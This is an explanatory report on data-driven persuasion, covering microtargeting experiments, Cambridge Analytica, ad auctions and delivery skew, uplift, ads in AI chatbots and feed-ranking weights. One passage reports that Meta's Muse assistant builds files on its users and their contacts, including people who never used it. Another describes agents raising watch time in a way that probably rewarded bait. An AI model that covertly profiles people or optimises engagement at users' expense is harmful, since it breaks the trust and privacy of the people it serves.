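# Data-driven persuasion on platforms: how it works, what it changes and how it is limited

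## What is data-driven persuasion, and what came before it?

Data-driven persuasion is the use of records about people's behaviour to decide who receives a message, which version they receive and when. Persuasion here means changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication, whether through an advert for running shoes or a canvasser's doorstep pitch. Manipulation is a narrower term for influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their ability to weigh reasons, though scholars disagree about where it begins.

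In *Does Microtargeting Work?*, Jacobs-Harukawa distinguishes two ways campaigners can use such records. Targeting means choosing who receives a message, and tailoring means changing the message to suit the recipient. Microtargeting means doing either of these with several personal attributes at once, at the level of small groups or individuals.

Several steps lie between a record of someone's behaviour and a vote or a purchase. A platform or campaign collects behavioural data, such as clicks, viewing time, purchases, location and contacts. It uses the data to predict something about each person, such as how likely they are to vote. The prediction helps determine exposure, meaning who is shown a message. Some of those people pay attention to the message, fewer change a belief because of it, and fewer still go on to act.

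Any of these links can fail. Data go out of date, and phone numbers on American voter rolls can be twenty years old, according to *Political Campaigns and Big Data* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2014). A model that predicts well for the people whose data trained it can predict badly for everyone else. People may scroll past a message, read it carefully and disagree, or agree but stay at home on election day.

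Suppose a campaign targets 1,000,000 people. The platform shows the message to 40% of them, a quarter of those attend to it, and 1% of the attentive change their vote:

1,000,000 × 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.01 = 1,000 votes.

The figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies generally. Because the rates multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the total, and one low rate keeps the total low. A thousand votes would be negligible in most national elections, but would have been more than enough to change the result in Florida in 2000, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes.

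The chain is a way to organize the steps, and people do not always follow it in order. For example, a campaign can get its existing supporters to the polls without changing anyone's opinion. *Aggregate Effects of Large-Scale Campaigns on Voter Turnout* (Enos and Fowler, 2015) uses television markets that straddle state borders to isolate the effect of campaigning, and estimates that the 2012 presidential campaigns raised turnout by 7 to 8 percentage points in heavily targeted states. That effect is large, but we can learn little from it about whether the campaigns won people over.

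A percentage point is the unit for a difference between two percentages. A rise from 40% to 43% is an increase of 3 percentage points, or 7.5% of the starting figure. Researchers measure attitudes on different scales, so they often report effects on attitudes in standard deviations instead. The standard deviation describes how much people differ on the outcome to begin with. If ratings of a politician on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 20, a message that raises the average rating by 2 has an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. That would move a person from the middle of the population to above about 54% of it.

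The most trustworthy figures of either kind come from randomised experiments, in which researchers assign people at random to receive the message or not, then compare the two groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else. Without it, a campaign that sends adverts to likely supporters will find that people who saw its adverts support it, but won't know whether the adverts had any effect.

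### From broadcasting to platforms

People tailored messages to their audiences long before computers existed. Pacific Standard's *Obama's Not-So-Big Data* gives the example of DeWitt Clinton, who ran against James Madison for the US presidency in 1812. He defended the war with Britain in the South and West and denounced it in the Northeast. Broadcasting made this harder because everyone watching a channel saw the same advert, supporters and opponents alike. Campaigns learned how people had responded from polls, which described the public in aggregate. Even in the 1990s, a "numbers-driven" campaign was one that watched its polls closely. Nickerson and Rogers recall that an adviser to Bill Clinton polled the public to choose the president's holiday destination (Jackson Hole, Wyoming).

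*The Strategic Use of Microtargeting* (Repp, 2026) describes how, from the 1970s, better polling and demographic data allowed campaigns to send different direct mail to different groups of voters. Mail firms were using consumer data to model households long before most political consultants took an interest in statistics.

The data for doing the same with individual voters came from voter files, which American states keep to ensure that only eligible citizens vote, and only once. The files hold names, addresses and birth dates, and show whether each person voted in past elections, but not for whom. Before a 2002 federal law, states did not have to keep electronic copies of this voting history. Campaigns relied on rules of thumb based on a person's party registration, how the precinct had voted, and whether the person was a "3 of 4 voter", meaning one who had turned out in three of the last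 four general elections.

Predictive scores replaced these rules, and Nickerson and Rogers describe their use as rising dramatically after 2004. A behaviour score estimates how likely a person is to vote or donate. A support score runs from 0 to 100 and estimates the percentage of people with that score who prefer the candidate. Someone with strong opinions may still score 50 because the model cannot predict which candidate they prefer. A responsiveness score estimates how much contact from the campaign would change what a person does. This change is called the uplift, and it is what a persuader wants to know. To estimate it, a campaign runs a randomised experiment on a sample, polls both groups afterwards, works out which kinds of people responded to the contact, and then looks for more people like them. Nickerson and Rogers caution that predicting who will respond is difficult.

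Barack Obama's campaigns of 2008 and 2012 made these methods famous. The 2012 campaign had email addresses for 20 million supporters, compared with 3 million for John Kerry's campaign in 2004, and a program named Narwhal merged its online, doorstep and fundraising records into one database. Estimates of the database's size range from about 15 terabytes, according to the campaign's chief analytics officer, to over 50, but its contents matter more than its size. Nickerson and Rogers found that most of the consumer data on sale, such as magazine subscriptions and car purchases, added nothing to predictions once a model included people's past behaviour. The most useful data to buy were up-to-date phone numbers. The other valuable information came free from public records, or from citizens themselves when they donated, volunteered, and opened or ignored emails.

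It is unclear whether any of this won the election. Obama led Mitt Romney for almost the whole race, and Nickerson, who had been the 2012 campaign's "director of experiments", told The Intercept (2015) that nobody could quantify the value big data had added.

In all these cases, the campaign held the list and chose whom to contact. On a platform, it can hand over much of that work. During the 2016 Brexit referendum, the official Leave campaign gave personal data to a Canadian contractor, AggregateIQ, which used Facebook's standard tools to find other users who resembled the people in the data. By the 2025 German federal election, some parties had handed over even more of the work. One practitioner told Repp that almost all of them had publicly disowned microtargeting, and that recommendation algorithms now did it for them without their having to do anything.

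The most important change here is feedback on each individual. A platform can record whether a person paused, clicked, or came back to buy, and use that to decide what to show them next. Testing can therefore continue without a break, and it now takes little money or time. Jacobs-Harukawa trained a working advert-targeting model with free software and put it into use in under an hour. Outsiders also see much less of the advertising. Rival campaigns and journalists could watch a television advert, but an advert aimed at a few thousand people may be noticed only by them and the company that carried it. DeWitt Clinton would have recognized the appeals themselves and the habit of telling different audiences different things.

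### Cambridge Analytica

The Cambridge Analytica case has shaped public ideas about data-driven persuasion more than any other. SCL, a British group of companies, used the Cambridge Analytica name to sell voter profiling to political campaigns. Cambridge Analytica filed for bankruptcy in May 2018, amid a scandal over its use of Facebook data. Two regulators investigated, and their findings differ a good deal from the popular account.

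The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined how the firm got its data. According to the *Opinion of the Commission*, written by Noah Joshua Phillips in December 2019, SCL signed a contract in June 2014 with a company belonging to Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the University of Cambridge. Kogan owned a Facebook app that could collect data about its users' friends, even if those friends had never used the app. Facebook had announced that it would end this access, but it gave existing apps another year. Survey firms offered Americans a few dollars each to answer questions and connect the app to their accounts. Half at first refused. Kogan and the firm then added a promise that "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information", but they collected each user's Facebook ID, which leads to the user's profile.

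In this way they took data from 250,000 to 270,000 American users and from 50 to 65 million of their friends. Kogan used the survey answers to train a model that predicted personality from the pages people had "liked", applied it to friends who hadn't taken the survey, and helped match the results to voter records. The FTC's commissioners voted 5–0 that Cambridge Analytica had deceived the app's users, and ordered it to delete the data. The company never answered the complaint, so the commissioners accepted the alleged facts as undisputed and no court tested them. In a related case, Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion FTC penalty for breaking an earlier privacy order.

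The UK's Information Commissioner's Office investigated what the firm did with the data, and in its final account to Parliament, the ICO (2020) described searching 31 servers and 700 terabytes of material. SCL's marketing had claimed "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans," which the investigators thought was probably an exaggeration. Among other files, they found about 50 data points each on 160 million people from voter files, 3,000 each on 100 million from a consumer database, and 570 Facebook likes each for 30 million. A person who appeared in every individual-level file on the ICO's incomplete list would have had roughly 4,100 data points, and most people would have had far fewer.

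The methods were also ordinary. Staff downloaded standard open-source software and tried different models until one predicted well. The ICO saw no proprietary technology in this and judged that the predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the training data. It also found internal messages in which employees doubted the company's public claims.

The belief that Cambridge Analytica played a role in the Brexit vote has been particularly persistent; Repp still lists the referendum among the firm's activities. The ICO concluded that Kogan's data could not have been used in the referendum, because the data he gave the firm was about registered American voters. It did find signs that the firm had done a small amount of work for the campaign group Leave.EU, on a political party's membership data.

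The two investigations documented the data and the predictions in detail. The ICO believed that the likely purpose of the work was targeted political advertising, but it could not determine which of Kogan's data, if any, had been used in a specific campaign. Neither regulator tried to measure whether any voters changed their minds.

### Two early readings

Scholars had taken opposed positions before the scandal broke. In *Engineering the public* (2014), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that several developments were combining into a new kind of political power: opaque computer models of individuals, the use of behavioural science to persuade, experiments run on the public in real time, and a new class of power brokers who own the data or the social media environments. On this view, the danger is that one side knows a great deal about the other and can keep testing what works, while the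 people being targeted cannot see that it is happening. Shoshana Zuboff, who popularised the term "surveillance capitalism", argued that companies treat human behaviour as raw material for predictions they can sell, and that they have a commercial reason to shape behaviour as well as forecast it.

Both describe a capacity and an incentive. How well the persuasion works is a separate, empirical question, and Jacobs-Harukawa points out that people in the ethical debate have often assumed the answer.

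In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 field experiments on American campaigns and added nine of their own. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on whom people vote for in a general election is zero. Taken literally, the average effect of contact in the last two months before the election was 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800. The largest effect they thought the evidence could support was one in 175. The invented campaign above, which won one vote for every 400 people shown its message, falls between these two figures.

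They explain that by the last weeks of a general election, people have heard most of the arguments they care to remember, and nearly all of them vote by the party label on the ballot. But in votes on ballot measures, where there is no party label, contact moved people by about 3 points on average. Contact months before a general election also had some effect when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect had disappeared by election day.

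This revives the 1940s thesis that campaigns have "minimal effects". Critics of the older work had replied that rival campaigns might each have large effects that cancel out. That objection does not apply to these experiments, because an opponent who does not know which voters are in the treatment group cannot aim a response at them. But the experiments dealt mainly with letters, phone calls and doorstep visits, and Kalla and Broockman note that they had less evidence about online advertising. The experiments also did not test how a platform might change opinion over years on matters where no party label helps people decide, which is closer to what worried Tufekci and Zuboff.

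In one of the exceptions Kalla and Broockman report, experiments made persuasion more effective. Working America, a canvassing organisation, ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to find out which voters its conversations persuaded, and then concentrated on similar voters. They report that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls, experience and intuition would have. They add that the method finds persuadable voters only in some elections, and that few campaigns have the money and skill to use it. Platforms, however, routinely run experiments on their users. The two camps can agree on nearly all the evidence above and still disagree about whether cheap, constant testing makes such results common.

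## How do advertising systems use personal data to choose who sees a message?

An advertiser describes an audience, and the platform then chooses which members of that audience see the advert. Researchers call this second step ad delivery. Arguments about microtargeting are mostly about the first step, but delivery can change the audience considerably, sometimes without the advertiser knowing. Most of the public evidence concerns Facebook and Instagram. Meta, which owns both platforms, keeps a public archive of political adverts, and researchers can also buy adverts on both platforms and see which audiences they reach.

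### Collecting data and matching it to people

*Ad Delivery Algorithms* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) described where Facebook got its information about people at the time. Some probably came from Facebook itself, including people's profiles, the pages they liked, how they interacted with posts, and what their friends were like. The rest came from other apps, from phones, which supplied locations, and from data brokers, which compile and sell records about people. Many websites also carried the Facebook Pixel, code that reports visitors' actions to Facebook. If someone looks at boots in an online shop, the Pixel can report the visit, and Facebook can connect it to that person's account.

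Facebook used such data to infer attributes that advertisers could choose from a menu, such as an interest in Elizabeth Warren or "Likely engagement with US political content (Conservative)". It did not disclose how it assigned them. The system that ranks adverts also uses data that is harder to interpret. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025), Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, most of whom work for Meta, report that the company represents each user as a list of 72 numbers. The list condenses information that helps to predict reactions to adverts, including the pages a person has liked and how often they have clicked on adverts. The system will tend to predict similar reactions for a woman whose numbers resemble those of many conservatives, even if nobody has labelled her a conservative.

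Advertisers supply some of the data themselves. In 2019 they could upload up to 15 kinds of identifying detail to Facebook, including names, email addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth. Facebook compared these with its own records and built an audience from the accounts that matched. Anyone it could not match was left out, so a political campaign with twenty-year-old phone numbers would fail to reach some of its voters. Facebook stopped telling advertisers how many of their records had matched after researchers found that the counts could reveal private information about individuals.

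### Choosing an audience

A custom audience, in Meta's terms, is built from an advertiser's own data, which may be an uploaded list of voters or customers, or the visits that tracking code has recorded on the advertiser's website. An advert aimed at a custom audience is a list-targeted advert. The advertiser can also supply an existing group and ask for a lookalike audience, made up of users who resemble the people in it. The platform works out which similarities matter. AggregateIQ used lookalike audiences for the Leave campaign.

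Bär, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram*, studied 81,549 adverts from the 2021 German federal election, on which parties and candidates had spent €9.8 million. About 72% used some form of targeting beyond age, gender and an ordinary choice of location. The parties often used custom and lookalike audiences, and they also selected people by interests, behaviour and employer (police officers, for example, or staff of Ford Deutschland). But they relied more on excluding people than on selecting them. They typically started with a broad audience, removed some groups and let Meta choose which of the remaining people would see the advert.

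Adverts with more targeting criteria also tended to get fewer views per euro. This is a correlation, and parties may have used narrow targeting for people who were expensive to reach anyway.

### The auction

Whenever a user is about to see an advert, the platform holds an auction among all the adverts whose audiences include that user. The highest bid does not always win. A Facebook handbook for advertisers, *Your Guide to Facebook Bid Strategy*, gives the rule:

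total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + user value

The bid is what the advertiser would pay for the result it wants, such as a click or a sale. The estimated action rate is the probability that showing the advert to this person will lead to that result. User value covers the quality of the advert, people's experience after they click, how often they have already seen it, and the good and bad reactions it has had or is likely to have. Burtch and colleagues (2025) describe the same components but group the estimated action rate and user value together as "ad relevance". Personal data matter mostly through the estimated action rate, because it gives the same advert a different score for each person.

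Suppose a charity bids $10 per donation and a shoe shop bids $5 per click. Both include Maria and Tom in their audiences. The platform predicts that Maria has a 0.4% chance of donating and Tom a 0.1% chance, and that each has a 0.5% chance of clicking on the shop's advert. User value doesn't affect the result if it is the same for both adverts.

| | Charity | Shoe shop | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
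| Maria | $10 × 0.4% = $0.040 | $5 × 0.5% = $0.025 | Charity |
| Tom | $10 × 0.1% = $0.010 | $5 × 0.5% = $0.025 | Shoe shop |

The charity targeted both people but reached only Maria. To show Tom its advert, it would have to bid more than $25 per donation or have an advert whose user value was at least 1.5 cents higher than the shop's. It may never find out that it missed Tom, since it sees only totals for its campaign. It may not have chosen its bid either. Ali and colleagues note that bids are hard to set well without knowing how the auction is going, so the natural course is to give Facebook a budget and let it bid.

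After the advert appears, the system records what the person does. A click, a purchase or a decision to hide the advert becomes data for training the next version of the model. This makes predictions more accurate for the kinds of people who see an advert often, but the system gathers little data about those who rarely see it. If its estimate for people like Tom was too low, it will record few responses that could correct the error unless the platform deliberately shows some adverts to people who seem unlikely to respond.

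### Audits of political adverts

Under the auction rule, two political adverts with the same audience and budget may reach different people. Ali and colleagues tested this in 2019 by spending about $13,700 on adverts for Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, along with neutral ones that encouraged people to vote. Facebook reported where an advert's viewers were but not their politics, so the researchers uploaded a list of registered Democrats from one half of North Carolina's media markets and registered Republicans from the other half. A viewer's location therefore revealed their party. The researchers repeated the test with the halves swapped. Democrats made up about 69% of the people who saw the Sanders advert, 47% of those who saw the neutral one and 39% of those who saw the Trump advert.

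At least some of this difference came from Facebook's predictions about the adverts' content, rather than from the clicks of the first people who saw them. The researchers tested this with three adverts that looked identical, with an American flag and a call to register to vote. Anyone who clicked went to the same official voting page, so people had no reason to react to the three adverts differently. But when Facebook's software checked the links, the researchers' server sent it a copy of Trump's campaign site, Sanders's site or a neutral page, depending on the advert. The adverts still reached different audiences. Reaching a given number of conservatives cost 1.5 times as much with the advert that seemed to lead to Sanders's site as with the one that seemed to lead to Trump's.

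In another test, the researchers limited each advert to one showing per person per week, which pushed the system to try to reach the whole audience. After seven days, Trump's advert had reached 21,792 people in a conservative audience, Sanders's had reached 17,964 and the neutral advert about 23,000. In a liberal audience, it cost $21 to reach a thousand people with Sanders's advert and more than $40 with Trump's. A campaign could therefore reach the other side's supporters, but had to pay much more.

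These were small adverts from an account with no public following, and the skew was weaker in larger audiences. It disappeared when the researchers targeted lists of political campaign donors. The researchers suggest that Facebook knew too little about these donors to predict their politics, but this is a guess.

Later experiments used real parties' accounts. For *The Cost of Reach*, three Dutch parties ran 135 identical adverts during the 2022 municipal elections. One party paid 9% to 11% less per thousand people reached than the others. Women, people aged 18 to 24 and people with less education cost more to reach, whichever party was advertising. *United in Diversity, Divided by Algorithms*, by Votta, Kruschinski and colleagues, extended the design to 30 parties in eight countries before the 2024 European Parliament election. The parties ran 630 adverts with the same text asking people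 to vote, each on a budget of €1 a day. Within a country, prices for the same advert differed by up to 27%, but the average difference between parties was 4%.

These gaps are much smaller than the ones Ali and colleagues found. One likely reason is that the European adverts all had the same neutral content, so the system could distinguish them only by advertiser. In the American tests, the content differed too. If this is right, an advert's content affects its delivery more than the advertiser's identity does, and the price differences between parties' ordinary, partisan adverts could be larger than 4%.

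Studies of real campaigns cover far more adverts but cannot hold everything else constant. Bär and colleagues found that in Germany in 2021, the far-right AfD reached about 13% more men than its targeting implied, while the Greens reached 5% more women. Every party except the AfD reached a younger audience than it had targeted. The AfD also got 203 views per euro, compared with an average of 127 and only 36 for the Greens. They concluded that the algorithm favours populist parties, but their evidence is mixed. They trained a model to predict an advert's views per euro from its targeting, timing and other features. The AfD did only 2.2% better than predicted, while the FDP, a pro-business party that is not populist, did 10.1% better. The model's inputs also included the party's identity, so its predictions may already have included some of the AfD's advantage. The model explained only 40%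 of the variation, so much of the rest may be due to causes that the public data do not record.

The newest study, *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (Bär, Corso and colleagues, 2026), covers more than 110,000 adverts that did not target men or women specifically, from 25 countries during the 2024 European Parliament campaign. Men's share of the audience minus women's share was 6.2 percentage points higher for populist parties' adverts than for other parties', after adjusting for content, timing, age targeting and country. This means men's share was about 3 points higher, because women's share was lower by the same amount. Compared with adverts from parties of the centre, those from far-right parties had a more male audience and those from far-left parties a more female one.

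The researchers think the most plausible explanation is that the system learned from past engagement that men respond more to this kind of advert, but they say their data cannot prove it. Meta's records did not show which interests, behaviours or job titles the parties had targeted, and a party that targets football fans will reach mostly men even if the algorithm does not favour them.

The direct way to measure skew is to compare the people who were eligible to see an advert with those who saw it. Only the platform has both numbers. A legal settlement about housing adverts requires Meta to report them for each group, according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). An outside reviewer then repeats the calculation, but uses Meta's figures and has little ability to check them. Gender skew is also harder to measure on Google because Google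 does not assign a gender to every user. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which examines a government agency's Google campaign, measures skew as the male share of views only among users whose gender Google has inferred.

### Who will act, and who will respond?

The auction depends on a forecast of what people will do after they see an advert, but an advertiser needs to know the uplift, which is the change that the advert would cause. Suppose Ruth has a 10% chance of donating to a charity if she sees its advert and a 9% chance if she does not. Omar's chances are 3% and 1%. A system that maximises donations after exposure will pick Ruth, because 10% is more than 3%, even though the advert would raise her chance of donating by only 1 percentage point and Omar's by 2.

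The mistake is easy to miss in a campaign's results. If 1,000 people like Ruth see the advert, about 100 will donate, and 90 of them would have donated anyway. If 1,000 people like Omar see it, only 30 will donate, but 20 of those donations are new. Suppose the charity pays $10 for every donation that follows an advert. Each new donation then costs $100 from people like Ruth and $15 from people like Omar. The charity's reports will still show more than three times as many donations from people like Ruth.

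Platforms predict actions, such as donations, because they can observe them. Each time the system shows an advert, it can record whether the person donated and use that to train the model. Uplift is how much seeing the advert changes a person's chance of donating. Nobody can observe it for an individual, who either saw the advert or didn't, so estimating it takes a randomised experiment.

Meta lets advertisers run an experiment with a control group, which it calls a Lift test. As Burtch and colleagues explain, the auction runs as usual for everyone, but if the advertiser wins the auction for someone in the control group, the system shows that person the runner-up's advert instead. The test measures the campaign's average uplift among the people the system chose to reach, so the auction cannot use the result to choose between two individuals. Meta's A/B tests compare two adverts without a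 control group and count only the actions that follow each advert. They cannot show which advert has the larger uplift, and the two adverts may also reach different kinds of people.

The difference between predicting sales and predicting uplift (the sales an advert causes) matters most when many people would have acted without the advert. If hardly anyone would buy an obscure gadget without seeing an advert for it, the advert causes nearly every sale that follows, so predicting sales works well. It works badly for regular customers and loyal supporters, who were likely to act anyway. Many custom audiences consist largely of these people, because a shop's customer list or a party's donor list is a record of who has acted before.

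Clicks avoid the problem in a narrow sense, since nobody can click on an advert they have not seen. But when a campaign is set to maximise clicks, the system tends to show the advert to enthusiasts. They may be the right people to ask for money, but they are a poor audience for an advert meant to change minds.

### Automated campaigns and generated adverts

Platforms now make more of the choices that advertisers used to make. Facebook's developer instructions, *Bidding*, list the advertiser's main inputs as a goal, a bid strategy and a budget. Advertisers can also let Meta's system decide whether an advert appears on Facebook or Instagram, which changes who is likely to see it. An advertiser who combines these settings with a broad audience in effect lets the delivery model choose who sees the advert. In 2019, when Google had just announced limits on political targeting, Ali and colleagues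 pointed out that requiring a campaign to use a broad audience gives the platform more say over who sees its adverts.

ChatGPT now carries adverts, and OpenAI has introduced similar automation for them. Advertisers can pay per click and have the system look for clicks likely to lead to a purchase or another result they want, AdNews reported in *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Ads* (2026).

Data on people's behaviour is also starting to shape the wording of adverts. A Meta tool suggests alternatives to an advertiser's text, such as a shorter version or one phrased as a question. The advertiser can run up to five versions at once, and the delivery system favours those that perform best. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a language model for this tool using people's clicks. Meta started with past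 adverts that had the same image and audience but different text, and marked the version with the higher click rate as the better one. It used these pairs to train a second model to score any advertising text. It then adjusted the language model to write text that scored well, with penalties for straying too far from its original behaviour and for writing too much.

They tested the resulting model, AdLlama, on 34,849 American advertisers over ten weeks in early 2024. Half were randomly assigned an earlier model, which Meta had trained to imitate good adverts. Click rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, which would turn 30 clicks per 1,000 views into about 32. Better writing may not explain all of the improvement, because advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their adverts, which gave the delivery system more to choose from.

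Both models were small and are now old, so the figure is weak evidence of what current models can do. The training goal, getting clicks, has more lasting importance. The researchers used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal, though they acknowledge that advertisers ultimately want purchases. A model trained this way learns which words get people to click, but the training data doesn't show whether those people changed their minds or bought something they would not have bought otherwise. The model learned from everyone's clicks together, so it did not write a different advert for each person.

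### Conversations as advertising data

Until recently, platforms mostly had to infer what people wanted from their behaviour. Someone who visits three websites about mattresses, for example, might be shopping or just curious. People often tell an AI assistant directly what they want, and they may add their budget, reasons and doubts. A user might ask which mattress under $800 is best for a bad back, which makes it clear that they are shopping.

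Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to target adverts on 16 December 2025, according to *Meta is using private AI chats for ads* (2025) by Proton, which sells privacy software, including a rival assistant. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a free personal assistant that can help people buy things (Hutchinson, *Meta launches Muse personal AI*, 2026). For *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), TIME's reporters reviewed internal instructions that show Muse building files on its users and their contacts, including people who have never used it. Such files would be valuable to an advertising system, but their existence does not show that Meta uses them for adverts.

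OpenAI draws on conversations in a more limited way. It shows adverts to people on ChatGPT's free plan and its cheaper Go plan, and chooses them by the topic of the current conversation, without using past chats or stored memories (Pogorelec, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, 2026). *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model infers what the person wants from several turns of the conversation and runs the auction. If someone asks about hiking in Scotland, then rain, then jackets, a system that reads all three messages can choose a more suitable advert than one that reads only the last. Using only the current conversation may also protect people less than it seems to, since a single long conversation can reveal a great deal about them.

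OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the company's annualised advertising revenue at $1 billion, less than 200 days after launch, with tens of thousands of advertisers. The company says that adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it labels them clearly. It also checks whether a conversation is suitable for advertising, to keep adverts away from emotionally vulnerable people.

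Advertisers can send records of their sales back to OpenAI, which gives it the same kind of feedback loop that Facebook has. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports early results that mix the two kinds of evidence that Ruth and Omar illustrate. For WeightWatchers, each new customer credited to ChatGPT adverts cost 15.3% less than one credited to its search adverts. This figure counts people who signed up after an advert, even if they would have done so anyway. For Dose, a wellness brand, a measurement firm reported a statistically significant uplift, with 67% of the additional purchases coming from new customers. OpenAI is also exploring experiments that compare different geographical areas.

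*Reimagining advertising with AI* describes Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI began testing in September 2026. A person who clicks on an advert in ChatGPT can start a conversation with an AI agent that the advertiser sponsors. The auction still determines who sees the advert, but the message that follows can now depend on the person's replies.

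## How do feeds decide what gets attention?

A feed ranks posts much as an advertising system ranks adverts, except that nobody bids. The platform predicts how each user will react to each post, turns the predictions into a score, and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top. These reactions are called engagement, which covers anything measurable that people do with a post, such as liking it, replying, sharing it or watching to the end. X, formerly Twitter, has published large parts of its ranking code since 2023, so its For You feed is the best-documented example.

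### From candidates to a feed

No platform can score every post for every user, so its feed system first gathers a manageable set of candidates. X's system collects about 1,700 posts when someone opens the For You feed, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which traced each step through code that X released in 2025. Some of the posts come from accounts the person follows, and the system finds the others with models of users' interests and interactions.

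A second model then predicts how likely this person is to like each post, reply to it, repost it, report it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, which reflects how much the platform values that reaction, and adds up the results. X gives the formula in its own documentation:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. These weights are invented.

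| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.20 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.54 |

Post B goes first, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. If the reply weight were below 1.5, post A would go first. Unwelcome reactions have negative weights. If the user also had a 1% chance of marking post B "not interested", and that reaction had a weight of −40, post B would lose 0.40 points and fall below post A.

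Rules then adjust the result. X removes posts that are too old, that the person has already seen, or that its systems have flagged as unsafe. By default, the 2025 code also multiplied the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75, though X could override this with a setting outside the published code. Finally, the system mixes in adverts and other modules.

As with adverts, what the person does next becomes training data. Engineers also test new versions of the formula on live users and keep those that improve the platform's chosen measures. AI agents have begun to do some of this work. In one case in *AgentX* (2026), agents tried to increase watch time on a working recommender. They first raised the score of every post likely to prompt further activity after viewing. This probably rewarded bait as well as good posts, so they restricted the boost in a second round.

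### Real weights

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that in March 2023 X's feed weighted a like at 0.5, a retweet at 1 and a reply at 13.5. A reply that the post's author then engaged with counted 150 times as much as a like. X published a new set of working weights on 13 August 2026. The weight of a reply had fallen to 5, and copying a post's link counted 40 times as much as a like, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026).

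The weights have changed again since. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's summary of a release from after 24 November 2026, lists these:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Click | 0.274 |
| Like | 0.708 |
| Sending the post in a private message | 5 |
| Copying the link | 20 |
| Reply between people who follow each other | 20 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −55.72 |
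| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights in such a list multiply the chance that this viewer will do something, and that the formula does not count what other people have already done. Many people misread this when a like was worth 0.5 and concluded that one report cancelled out 468 likes. With the November weights, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a report takes 0.023 points off a post's score, about as much as a 3.3% chance of a like adds. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large to have any effect. The heavy penalties also give users some control. The Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out in its analysis of the 2023 formula that people can improve their feeds by spending a little time marking what they don't want.

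In 2021, former Facebook employee Frances Haugen disclosed internal documents that revealed the weights Facebook used to rank posts. The Wall Street Journal reported that a 2018 change to the feed gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a "significant" comment. According to the Washington Post, emoji reactions, including the angry face, had each counted as much as five likes since 2017. Facebook's data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and in September 2020 the company cut the weight of the angry face to zero. We can't infer how Meta ranks posts now from figures this old.

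Even X's code releases are incomplete. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the 2025 code depended on a model, list or setting that X had not published, and the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The August 2026 release added the missing weights, but outsiders still cannot confirm that X runs the published code.

Li and Gao think the main problem is that feeds add up the predicted reactions to a post. Whatever the weights, a high chance of quick reactions can then make up for a low chance of thoughtful ones. Among posts from the 2024 US election with the same total engagement, they found that replies made up 33% of engagement with posts that linked to low-credibility sites and 46% with posts that linked to credible ones. They then rebuilt X's 2023 ranking system in a simulation. Changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure advantage of low-credibility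 posts, and sometimes increased it. Holding back each post until its predicted replies and quotes passed a threshold worked better, and did not reduce total engagement. But the proposal treats replies as a sign of thought, and some replies are insults, so on a real platform the threshold might favour posts that start fights.

### Feedback loops

Ranking influences the reactions that the system later learns from. People are more likely to click on a post near the top, and the system treats their clicks as evidence that similar people will click too. Feeds also influence whom people follow. When someone follows a stranger after seeing one good post, more of that account's posts become candidates for their feed. Under X's 2025 default, those posts would also no longer lose a quarter of their score for coming from an account the person doesn't follow. Creators watch what spreads and make more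 of it. X now labels posts that seem designed to draw replies, and its documentation describes leaving predicted replies out of those posts' scores, though Mick could not confirm that this was in force.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) models the first loop and tests the model on people. In the model, every reader and news article has a political stance from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right). Readers arrive one at a time and click on one article, and they tend to choose articles that are high on the list and close to their own stance. A click adds 1 point to the article's popularity, which determines its position for later readers, and a like or share adds a further η points. A second setting, λ, controls personalisation. These points count in full in the ranking for the reader's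 own group (left, centre or right), but are multiplied by 1 − λ in the other groups' rankings. With η at 100 and λ at 1, a right-leaning reader who shares an article adds 101 points to its popularity among right-leaning readers and none elsewhere.

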